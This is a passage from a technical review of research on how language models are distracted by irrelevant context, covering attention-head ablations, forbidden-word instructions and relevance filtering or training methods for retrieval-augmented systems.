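The size of the effect depends on the meaning of the text. False statements raised the probability of the words they contained more than true statements did. Related facts could also help the model give the right answer. Llama-3.1-8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" or "football", but with "Spanish" when the prompt first included a sentence about Russians speaking Russian. Unrelated and random text slightly lowered the logit of the right answer in every model except Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the only one of the five trained to follow instructions.

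In one example, the prompt stated that the capital of Germany is Moscow and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. Llama-3.1-8B still ranked Abuja first, but Berlin came second and Moscow fourth. Abuja was only about 2.4 times as probable as Berlin (a lead of 0.86 logits) and 7.4 times as probable as Moscow (2.00 logits). Berlin didn't appear in the prompt, so its high rank presumably comes from the mention of Germany rather than from copying.

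### Switching off attention heads

To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues gave each head in Llama-3.1-8B an on-off switch. They trained the switches, leaving the model unchanged, to increase the right answer's lead over the distractor while turning off as few heads as possible. This picked out 36 heads for questions about capitals and between 30 and 110 for each of the other 14 kinds of fact.

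The table shows averages for capitals that the researchers had kept out of the search. A rank of 1 is the most probable token.

| Heads | Distracting sentence | Logit of right answer | Logit of distractor | Lead | Rank of distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on | No | 19.51 | 8.75 | 10.76 | 1,757 |
| All on | Yes | 20.68 | 12.99 | 7.69 | 38 |
| 36 off | No | 19.49 | 7.87 | 11.62 | 1,707 |
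| 36 off | Yes | 21.21 | 8.01 | 13.20 | 1,290 |

The sentence raised the distractor's logit by 4.24 with all heads on but by only 0.14 with the 36 heads off, so these heads account for most of the effect. In the Nigeria example, Berlin fell to 53rd place and Moscow to 68th.

The right answer ranked first in all four conditions, even though the sentence moved the distractor up more than 1,700 places. A passage can therefore have a large measurable influence inside a model without changing its answer. Selective use is about answers, so contextual entrainment alone doesn't show that a model fails to use material selectively.

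### Whole sentences

In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) measured how likely a model was to repeat a whole sentence from its prompt, since models answer in sentences. For example, they put "Paris is part of France" before a question about which country Tokyo is in. They found this entrainment effect across 26 models from seven families.

They searched for the responsible heads in six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They ran a separate search for each of 16 kinds of fact, called relations. For each model, they also made a shared set of the heads found in at least half of its searches, which came to 2% to 4% of all heads. The table shows averages for the six models. The second column gives the rise in log-probability per token when the sentence is in the prompt, and the other two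 give accuracy as a percentage.

| Heads switched off | Rise for the repeated sentence | Accuracy without the sentence | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5 | 60.7 |
| Random | 2.01 | 73.4 | 58.8 |
| Shared set | 1.11 | 75.2 | 64.5 |
| Set for that relation | 0.05 | 70.7 | 62.1 |

Switching off the heads for a given relation almost eliminated the tendency to repeat the sentence, but it recovered only 1.4 of the 16.8 points of accuracy lost when the sentence was added. Either some of the loss has another cause, or switching off the heads also reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell to 70.7% with the heads off even when the sentence was absent, which suggests some damage.

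The average loss also depends heavily on the base version of Gemma, which fell from 61.5% to 7.8%. Among the instruction-tuned models, which are closer to the ones in products, Gemma lost only 9.2 points and Llama 5.1, while Mistral gained 0.7. With the shared heads turned off, the instruction-tuned Llama scored 82.2%, almost the same as its 82.8% without the distracting sentence.

### One set of heads or many

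Niu and colleagues concluded that the heads are specific to each relation, because each search found a different set. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, disagree. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 19 relations with prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", and scored each set of heads by

recovery = lead regained by switching the heads off / lead lost to the distractor

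A set of 80 heads found by searching all the relations together had an average recovery of 1.46, compared with 1.40 for sets found by searching only the relation being tested. This joint set had about 33 heads in common with a typical single-relation set, where about 6 would be expected by chance. The joint set also did less harm to ordinary fact completion than the single-relation sets did. Heads that the single-relation searches rarely picked had a recovery of 0.08.

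A set of heads found on one relation worked best on that relation, and somewhat better on similar relations than on unrelated ones. Zheng and Shi therefore describe a shared core with more specialised heads around it, and they found the same pattern in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Liu and Chu also found shared heads, but theirs only halved the effect, while the relation-specific sets nearly removed it. The number of heads may explain the difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, 2% to 4% is about 20 to 40 heads, and when Zheng and Shi limited their shared set to 40 heads, its recovery fell to 0.72.

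A recovery above 1 means that switching off the heads did more than undo the distraction. This calls for caution because the searches rewarded any change that favoured the right answer. Niu and colleagues, and Zheng and Shi, checked that the models could still do tasks such as spelling correction and translation from a few examples. Those tasks require the model to use the prompt, but they are very different from answering a question from a retrieved passage.

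### Larger models

The studies also disagree about model size. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two older model families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. In Cerebras-GPT, a false statement about the question raised the logit of the wrong answer it gave by 9.69 in the smallest model (111 million parameters) and by 2.30 in the largest (13 billion). The rise for a random word grew from 0.82 to 1.97. The paper's fitted curve implies that the effect of true but unrelated statements, the closest match to an irrelevant passage, also grows by about half over the same range.

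Liu and Chu found instead that larger models were slightly more likely to repeat a false sentence and less likely to repeat a true one. They tested newer models and scored whole sentences rather than the next word, and either difference could explain the disagreement. None of these studies covers the largest commercial models, whose internal calculations outsiders can't inspect.

### Attention to a distractor

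An attention weight measures how much a head takes from a token, but not whether the head then makes that token more or less probable. A high weight on a distractor may therefore be part of how the model suppresses it.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) describe an attention head in GPT-2 Small that makes the model less likely to repeat a word from earlier in the text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict a second "love". The head attends to the first "love" and lowers the probability of repeating it, which makes "war" more likely. This suppression accounts for about 77% of the head's effect on ordinary web text.

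Attention to a wrong answer can grow as a model improves. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested Pythia models at several points in training on unfinished sentences that mention two people, one of them twice. In one sentence, Mary and John go to a store and John hands somebody a drink, so the missing last word is "Mary". Early in training, the 160-million-parameter model usually chose the repeated name and was correct only 31.7% of the time. At that stage, the attention head that later does most to suppress the repeated name gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention. That share grew as the model's accuracy recovered.

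Hu and colleagues found in OP-Bench that models attend more to memories than to the question, but this doesn't show that the attention caused the unwanted personalisation. The same limit applies to the attention that Lee and colleagues measured in NoisyBench.

Switching off a head is better evidence of cause because the researcher changes one part of the model and measures the result. It can still understate the head's importance, since other heads may compensate. McDougall and colleagues found that when they switched off heads that copy a name, the heads that suppress copying had less to suppress, so they lowered the name's probability less. In one task, this accounted for 39% of the compensation.

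### Naming what to avoid

An instruction such as "do not mention X" puts X in the prompt, so contextual entrainment could make the model more likely to write X. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 2,500 prompts that each had an obvious one-word answer. The study ran each prompt with and without an instruction not to use that word. For instance, the model had to name the capital of France without writing "Paris".

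The model broke the rule in 5% of its answers when the forbidden word had a probability below 20% before the instruction, and in 44% when that probability was at least 80%. The instruction raised the word's probability in about one in six prompts. This happened in 27% of the 624 prompts where the model's top answer broke the rule, and in 13% of the 1,876 where it complied. Naming the word can make the model more likely to use it, but in most failures the instruction lowered the word's probability too little or not at all.

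Rana also shows how attention measurements can mislead. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of the failures, but it did so in 93% of the successes too, so this pattern does not explain the failures.

Rana learned more by copying the model's internal state from the run without the instruction into the run with it, one layer at a time. Copying the early layers had no effect. Copying the last layers raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 38 percentage points in prompts where the model had complied, so the instruction's effect was present in those layers. In prompts where the model had not complied, it lowered the probability by up to 15 points, which suggests that the instruction had made the word more prominent.

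Other studies find that a forbidden concept remains detectable inside the model. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) asked models to describe an arctic environment without mentioning a white bear, and trained simple classifiers to detect the concept from the models' internal states. Overall, the concept was easiest to detect when the prompt asked for a white bear, somewhat harder when it forbade one, and much harder when it didn't mention one. Average attention to the concept's words was slightly lower when the prompt forbade the concept than when it asked for it, although attention rose in some heads. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that most models still represented a word more than usual after being told not to think about it.

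Detecting a concept inside a model doesn't show that the concept affects the answer, and a prompt that names a concept unavoidably leaves some trace of it there. In Ramnauth and Scassellati's study, when the prompt forbade a concept, the answers were only slightly closer in meaning to that concept than answers to a prompt that didn't mention it.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report that forbidding a word makes it more probable in most of nine open models, with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as an exception. However, their main comparison is between a ban followed by a little text and the same ban followed by a lot, and a word may be more probable soon after it appears whether or not the prompt forbids it. They also switched off attention heads one at a time and found some that raised the forbidden word's probability and others that lowered it.

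These results matter most for instructions that name specific content, such as "don't mention the user's fear of deep water". The words of the useless passage are already in the prompt, and "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information" names no specific content, so there is little for it to make more prominent.

### "Ignore the context"

The closest test of how a model internally handles an instruction about supplied text is in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024). Minder, Du and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a false statement, such as that the capital of France is London, and asked for the capital. One version of the prompt told the model to ignore the context, so the right answer was "Paris", and the other told it to listen only to the context, so the right answer was "London". The researchers first trained the model on this task, and counted a question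 as correct only if the model got both versions right.

Copying the output of the attention heads in layers 12 to 16 from one version into the other was enough to switch the answer. The answer appeared only at around layer 24, which suggests that the model first selects a source and then retrieves the answer from it.

The choice depends largely on a single direction in the model's internal state, in effect one number. Minder and colleagues removed the instruction from the prompt and set this number by hand at layer 16. The trained model then got 83% of the pairs right, compared with 95% with the instruction. With the same setting, the original model, which had no extra training, got 73% right, far more than with the written instruction. They found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-7B.

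An instruction can therefore change how a model uses supplied text. But this switch is between the whole context and the model's own knowledge, so setting it to "ignore" would make the model discount all the supplied text. The experiment did not give the model a useful passage alongside a useless one. If permission to ignore irrelevant material works through the same switch, it could make the model rely less on good passages too, but that is a guess.

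A search found no study that measures contextual entrainment, or the heads behind it, with and without permission to ignore irrelevant material. None of the entrainment studies described here put such an instruction in their prompts. The test would be cheap to run on an open model. For each passage, the experimenter would measure

shift = logit of the passage's answer with the passage − its logit without the passage

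once with the permission in the prompt and once with a neutral sentence of the same length. If the permission makes the model more selective, the shift should shrink for distractors and stay the same for passages that contain the right answer. If it causes blanket discounting, both shifts should shrink. Copying the model's internal state between the two runs, as Rana did, would then show which layers carry the permission's effect.

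## Relevance checks, filtering and training compared with an instruction

A model told that it may ignore irrelevant material has to identify and exclude that material while answering. Researchers have also tried judging relevance in a separate step, with an extra prompt or a second model, and have trained models to use passages more selectively. If a separate step helps where the instruction does not, a model may be able to judge relevance without acting on that judgement when it answers.

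### Naming the irrelevant conditions first

Wu, Shen and Jiang (2024), in *Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions*, argue that the permission is weak because it doesn't specify what to ignore. Their method for maths problems, called I3C, works as follows:

1. A program splits the problem into conditions with at most one number each.
2. An embedding model turns the conditions and the question into vectors. A condition becomes a suspect if its similarity to the question, or its average similarity to the other conditions, is below 0.5.
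3. The main model judges whether each suspect is relevant to solving the problem.
4. These judgements go at the top of the prompt, with an instruction to consider them and ignore the irrelevant conditions. The problem itself stays complete.

If step 2 finds no suspects, the prompt uses the plain permission instead.

The table compares I3C with telling the model that it may ignore irrelevant information. The test problems are 1,000 two-step and 1,000 longer problems from GSM-IC, and the 508 problems in SingleEq, which contain nothing irrelevant. All the prompts ask the model to think step by step, and none contains a worked example. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

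| Model | Problems | Neither | Permission | I3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | GSM-IC, two-step | 70.7 | 82.4 | 84.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | GSM-IC, longer | 62.5 | 64.3 | 71.4 |
| text-davinci-003 | SingleEq | 89.5 | 91.1 | 93.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GSM-IC, two-step | 87.0 | 89.2 | 92.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GSM-IC, longer | 82.0 | 84.4 | 88.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | SingleEq | 90.3 | 94.4 | 97.8 |

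I3C did better in every row of the comparison than telling the model it may ignore irrelevant material, but that instruction also helped. The comparison is more recent than Weston and Sukhbaatar's 2023 rerun, in which the instruction brought no consistent improvement. The instruction helped here without a worked example, so the lack of one probably doesn't explain their result.

The SingleEq results make the gains harder to interpret. These problems contain nothing to ignore, yet GPT-3.5 Turbo still gained 4.1 points from the permission and 7.5 from I3C, more than it gained on GSM-IC, so something other than ignoring irrelevant material must account for part of the gains. I3C's relevance judgements may contain a draft solution. For example, one problem asks how many of an actress's 100 plays she did not lead in, and a printed judgement includes the right answer, 20. A fairer control would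 give the model the same amount of extra working without asking about relevance.

### Telling the model or deleting the text

The judgements can also be used to remove the irrelevant conditions from the problem. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, this raised accuracy to 89.2% on the two-step problems and 84.8% on the longer ones. Leaving the conditions in place and telling the model what to ignore gave higher accuracy, at 92.7% and 88.6%.

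Wu, Shen and Jiang attribute the difference to wrong judgements of relevance. In one problem, a cobbler mends 3 pairs of shoes an hour, working 8 hours a day from Monday to Thursday and from 8 to 11 on Friday. An irrelevant sentence concerns the number of umbrellas Tom repaired. The model correctly dismissed the umbrellas but also dismissed the Friday hours. With both deleted, the remaining text gave 96 pairs instead of the correct 105, and the model made a further mistake and answered 24. When the full text stayed in the prompt, the model counted the Friday hours despite having judged them irrelevant, and answered 105.

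This supports leaving doubtful material in the prompt. Grouping memories under headings also does this. The approach works only if the model can override wrong relevance judgements while still following the right ones.

### When recognising a distractor isn't enough

*Enhancing Robustness in Large Language Models* tested harder distractors. The researchers built a test set, GSMIR, by taking 500 GSM8K problems and adding sentences that fit each story. For example, a problem in which Enrique sold 6 shirts might include his opinion that selling an average of 7 a day is best for profit. Judging from the reported totals, the set has about 2,000 variants.

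Their remedy, Analysis to Filtration (ATF), also has the model judge relevance first. After seeing examples of the analysis, the model goes through the problem clause by clause and identifies anything irrelevant. A second prompt tells it to rewrite the problem without that information, and it then solves the new version.

| Model and prompt | Original problems | With distractor | Permission added | ATF added |
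|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 16k, chain of thought | 77.8 | 55.2 | 43.6 | 64.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 16k, zero-shot | 77.5 | 52.4 | 45.8 | 70.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 16k, least-to-most | 75.9 | 56.7 | 52.4 | 72.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, chain of thought | 79.3 | 50.2 | 48.4 | 74.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, zero-shot | 75.6 | 52.0 | 58.9 | 71.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, least-to-most | 73.4 | 56.8 | 55.2 | 69.9 |

Permission to ignore irrelevant material lowered accuracy in five of these six rows and in both tests of a prompt without written reasoning. ATF raised accuracy in all eight cases. The researchers suspect that the permission made the model ignore context it needed, which would be blanket discounting. They could have checked this by adding the permission to the original problems, but they don't report doing so.

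Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that it could ignore irrelevant information had helped on GSM-IC, so the instruction's effect may depend on how well the distractor fits the problem. The worked examples in most of the GSMIR prompts could also have contributed.

The researchers also asked the model, in a separate prompt, whether each problem contained irrelevant information and what it was. It answered correctly up to 74.9% of the time. With chain of thought, the model failed 538 problems that it had solved before the distractor was added, and it had identified the distractor in 378 of these (70.3%). With the prompt that involved no reasoning, it had identified the distractor in 232 of 304 such problems (76.3%). The researchers conclude that models can identify irrelevant information but can't exclude it by themselves.

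These percentages are almost the same as the model's success rate on the whole test set, so being able to spot a distractor had little bearing on whether that distractor misled the model. If spotting distractors had protected the model, the ones it could spot would have been much rarer among its errors.

But the model was asked to find the irrelevant sentence and to solve the problem in separate prompts, so it may not have checked for relevance while solving the problem. The results therefore don't show that it identified the distractor and used it anyway. They suggest that just telling a model it may ignore irrelevant material often fails to make it use its ability to identify that material.

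### Checking an answer against its passage

Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, used a second model to check whether retrieved passages were relevant. The main model answers each question twice, once with the passage and once without. A much smaller entailment model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, then estimates the probability that the passage supports the first answer. If the probability is at least 50%, the system keeps that answer. Otherwise, it uses the answer given without the passage.

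For example, someone asks who plays Jason on *General Hospital*, and the search returns a page about the actor Jason Gerhardt, who played Cooper. The page doesn't support any answer to the question, so the system should return the closed-book answer, Steve Burton.

Yoran and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-13B on 500 questions from each of several sets. Natural Questions contains real search queries, 2WikiMQA has questions that need facts from several pages, and StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions such as whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift a rhinoceros. The table shows scores out of 100 for prompts whose worked examples included both high-ranked and low-ranked passages.

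| Question set | No passage | Top search result | Top result, filtered | Random passage | Random passage, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 22.0 | 29.4 |
| 2WikiMQA | 32.0 | 53.1 | 39.0 | 17.5 | 32.0 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 59.6 | 66.2 | 52.7 | 65.6 |

The filter removed almost all the harm from random passages, but it also greatly reduced the benefit of good ones. On Natural Questions, the gain from the top search result fell from 11.0 points to 7.4, and on 2WikiMQA it fell from 21.1 to 7.0.

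Whether that is worthwhile depends on the search. Suppose a share s of searches returns passages as useful as these top results and the rest return random ones. On Natural Questions, the filter costs 3.6 points in the first case and saves 7.4 in the second, so it pays when

3.6s < 7.4(1 − s), or s < 67%

On 2WikiMQA, s has to be below about 51%, so a system with a good search engine could do worse with this filter than without it.

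Yoran and colleagues examined 25 cases from each set in which the filter would have rejected a passage that had helped. In about half, the entailment model was wrong, since the passage did support the answer. In at least a third of the others, the answer was right but didn't follow directly from the passage, apparently because the language model had combined the passage with its own knowledge. A stricter or more accurate entailment check wouldn't recover those answers.

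The experiment doesn't include an instruction to ignore irrelevant passages, so it can't show whether the filter works better than one. It does show that the worked examples in the prompt affect accuracy. On Natural Questions with random passages, accuracy was 17.2% when all the examples came with top search results and 28.2% when the examples had no passages. Examples that always use their passage may teach a model to use whatever passage it gets.

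### Training on good and bad passages

As an alternative to the filter, Yoran and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B on questions paired with a top search result, a low-ranked result or a random passage, in equal proportions. The correct answer to a question stayed the same whichever passage came with the question. For Natural Questions, 1,000 training questions were enough, and each training run took at most three and a half hours on one GPU.

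On Natural Questions, the trained model scored 45.7 with the top result and 33.8 with a random passage. A version trained and tested without passages scored 34.1, so by comparison the top result raised the score by 11.6 points and the random passage lowered it by only 0.3. On 2WikiMQA, the gain was 24.7 points and the loss was 0.6. This is close to selective use, and unlike the filter, training didn't lose the benefit of useful passages.

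Including irrelevant passages in the training data helped the model when it was given random passages. A model trained only with top results scored 31.4 on Natural Questions and 37.5 on 2WikiMQA with random passages, compared with 33.8 and 41.6 for the mixed training. The two models did about equally well when given a top result. Unlike the rationale-aware reward, the mixed training didn't require the model to name the useful evidence.

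The ability may not transfer well. In *Where Does Robustness Live?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave the version trained on Natural Questions five passages at a time. It averaged 56.1% over seven question sets, below the 59.9% of a Llama-2-13B chat model without this training. It did worse even on Natural Questions, with 53.2% against 60.8%. The number of passages and the prompt both differed from those used in training, so this isn't a clean test of the method. But a developer might well change both after training a model.

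### Useless passages and partly useful ones

Lee, Kim and colleagues argue that such training combines two tasks. The model should extract nothing when every passage is useless, and pick out the evidence when a useful passage is mixed with useless ones. Their method, NeuRIT, trains the model on each task separately and changes only selected parts of it.

It first looks for individual neurons, the small units inside each layer, that respond to relevant or irrelevant documents. For a question q and a document d, each neuron gets the score

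A = (v(q, d) − v(q)) × the average effect of v on the probability of the answer

where v(q, d) is the neuron's activation with the document and v(q) its activation without. A high score means that the document changed the neuron and that the change affected the output. Using 389 questions, the researchers selected 100 neurons linked to relevant documents, 100 linked to irrelevant ones and 30 linked to both.

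In the first stage of training, the model receives five irrelevant documents and learns to stop without writing anything. Only the neurons linked to irrelevant documents change. In the second stage, it receives a mix of relevant and irrelevant documents and learns to write a summary of the relevant evidence. This stage changes all the selected neurons, plus the three layers with the most neurons linked to irrelevant documents or to both kinds.

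The table shows accuracy for Llama-3-8B-Instruct when the retrieved documents did or didn't contain the answer.

| Question set | Answer present, untrained | Answer present, NeuRIT | Answer absent, untrained | Answer absent, NeuRIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 79.2 | 86.7 | 20.4 | 25.8 |
| HotpotQA | 73.2 | 81.8 | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| SciQ | 71.1 | 82.5 | 17.5 | 20.4 |

The model improved in both conditions, as it would if it used documents selectively. The results include no closed-book scores, so it is unclear how much the useless documents still hurt performance. The results also don't show whether the model learned to abstain, because the test counts right answers and gives no credit for abstaining.

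The untrained model averaged 62.1% over five question sets. The first training stage alone, which teaches the model to reject useless material, lowered this to 61.2%. The second stage alone, which teaches it to extract evidence, raised the average to 66.4%, and both stages together raised it to 68.5%. Teaching a model only to reject useless material may therefore make it reject useful material too, while learning to extract evidence prevents this.

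The choice of layers mattered more than the individual neurons. Training the layers picked using randomly chosen neurons gave 63.7%, but leaving the selected neurons out of the second stage reduced performance by only 0.3 points.

No instruction was tested separately, but the system prompt for every model included an instruction to extract relevant information from the documents. Even the untrained model therefore had an instruction close to a request for selection. With that instruction in place, training raised the model's average across all seven question sets from 60.1% to 66.3%. Putting the most relevant documents first didn't help the untrained model, which then averaged 59.7%.

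### A learned filter for individual tokens

A filter doesn't have to accept or reject a whole passage. Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *ReFilter*, built one that weights every token and never puts the retrieved text in the prompt. A separate encoder turns each token of the retrieved text into a vector c. The filter combines this with h, the main model's internal state after reading the question, and calculates

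g = σ(w · [c; h] + b)

where w and b are learned and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. A g near 0 nearly removes the token, and a g near 1 keeps it. The filter also applies a learned weight for the token's position, then adds the weighted vectors together and feeds the result into the main model. Training rewards right answers and penalises large values of g, so the filter learns to keep little.

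The table gives average scores on four question sets, measured by overlap with the expected answer.

| Model | No retrieval | Passages in the prompt | ReFilter, trained on the same question set | ReFilter, trained on general data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20.9 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 25.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 28.0 | 30.3 | 36.9 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.3 | 18.7 | 25.2 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33.3 | 34.3 | 37.1 | 34.2 |

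ReFilter did best when its training questions came from the same set as the test questions. The ordinary system had no such training, so some of ReFilter's advantage in that case may come from learning the task rather than from filtering. When trained on general data, ReFilter was clearly better than the ordinary system with two models and slightly worse with the other two.

Chen, Ke and colleagues also replaced a third and then two thirds of the retrieved text with random medical text, and ReFilter lost less accuracy than the other systems. However, medical text is easy to recognise as irrelevant to general questions. In another test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing g, the part of ReFilter that compares each token with the question, lowered the average score only from 25.2 to 24.4 and raised the score on two of the four sets, so it is doubtful that judging relevance produced most of the improvement.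 The study did not compare ReFilter with a plain instruction.

### Rating worked examples

The same idea can apply to worked examples. *A Cooperative Multi-Agent Framework for Zero-Shot Named Entity Recognition* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model labels the names of people, places and other things in a sentence. As examples, the system retrieves 16 similar sentences that a model has already labelled. Many are poor examples. On one test set, about 87% of them contained none of the kinds of name in the sentence to be labelled.

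GPT-3.5 rated each example from 1 to 5 for how much it would help label a new sentence, then labelled that sentence with the examples and ratings in its prompt. The ratings raised scores on three test sets from 73.8 to 76.2, 45.4 to 48.0 and 48.4 to 50.0.

The poor examples stayed in the prompt, so this method is closer to I3C than to a filter. A developer could use the same ratings to remove every example rated below 3, for example, but the researchers didn't try this. Deleting mismatched examples helped some models a lot in the earlier tests with code documentation, but there the researchers already knew which examples were mismatched. Removal based on a model's ratings would sometimes discard a good example, which the model could still have used if it had stayed in the prompt with a low rating.

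### What the extra step costs

Telling a model that it may ignore irrelevant material adds one sentence to the prompt. I3C needs an average of 2.18 extra calls to the model per problem, and ATF needs two extra steps. Yoran and colleagues' filter needs a second answer and a check by another model. In one comparison, though, I3C was about as accurate as voting (taking the most common of ten answers) and took between a quarter and half of the time.

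With training, most of the extra computation happens before the model is in use. NeuRIT took about 17 hours on one high-end graphics processor, including 4.5 hours for the training itself. ReFilter was slower than ordinary retrieval for single questions (280 milliseconds against 212), but faster for batches of 64 (129 against 159 per question). It also needed 675 megabytes for stored vectors in that test. Both methods require access to the model's internal calculations, so developers can't use them with closed commercial models.

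A relevance check can also share the weaknesses of the model it is meant to help. In the problem about the actress, the irrelevant detail was that Tom bought tickets for 300 plays. When the model had to judge whether a different condition was relevant, it used the 300 plays in its working and concluded that the answer was 60. I3C then put that judgement in the final prompt, which introduced a new distractor, although the model still reached the right answer, 20.

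In GSMIR, the model failed to identify 24% to 30% of the distractors that had led it to a wrong answer, so a filter based on its judgement would have left them in place. The researchers argue that the distractors ATF misses are often weak, because the model still solved 45% to 57% of the problems containing them. But GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 50% to 57% of all the problems with distractors when given the same three kinds of prompt, so the missed distractors don't seem to have been weaker than the rest. A separate entailment model may make different mistakes from the main model, but it also rejects passages that the main model could have used.
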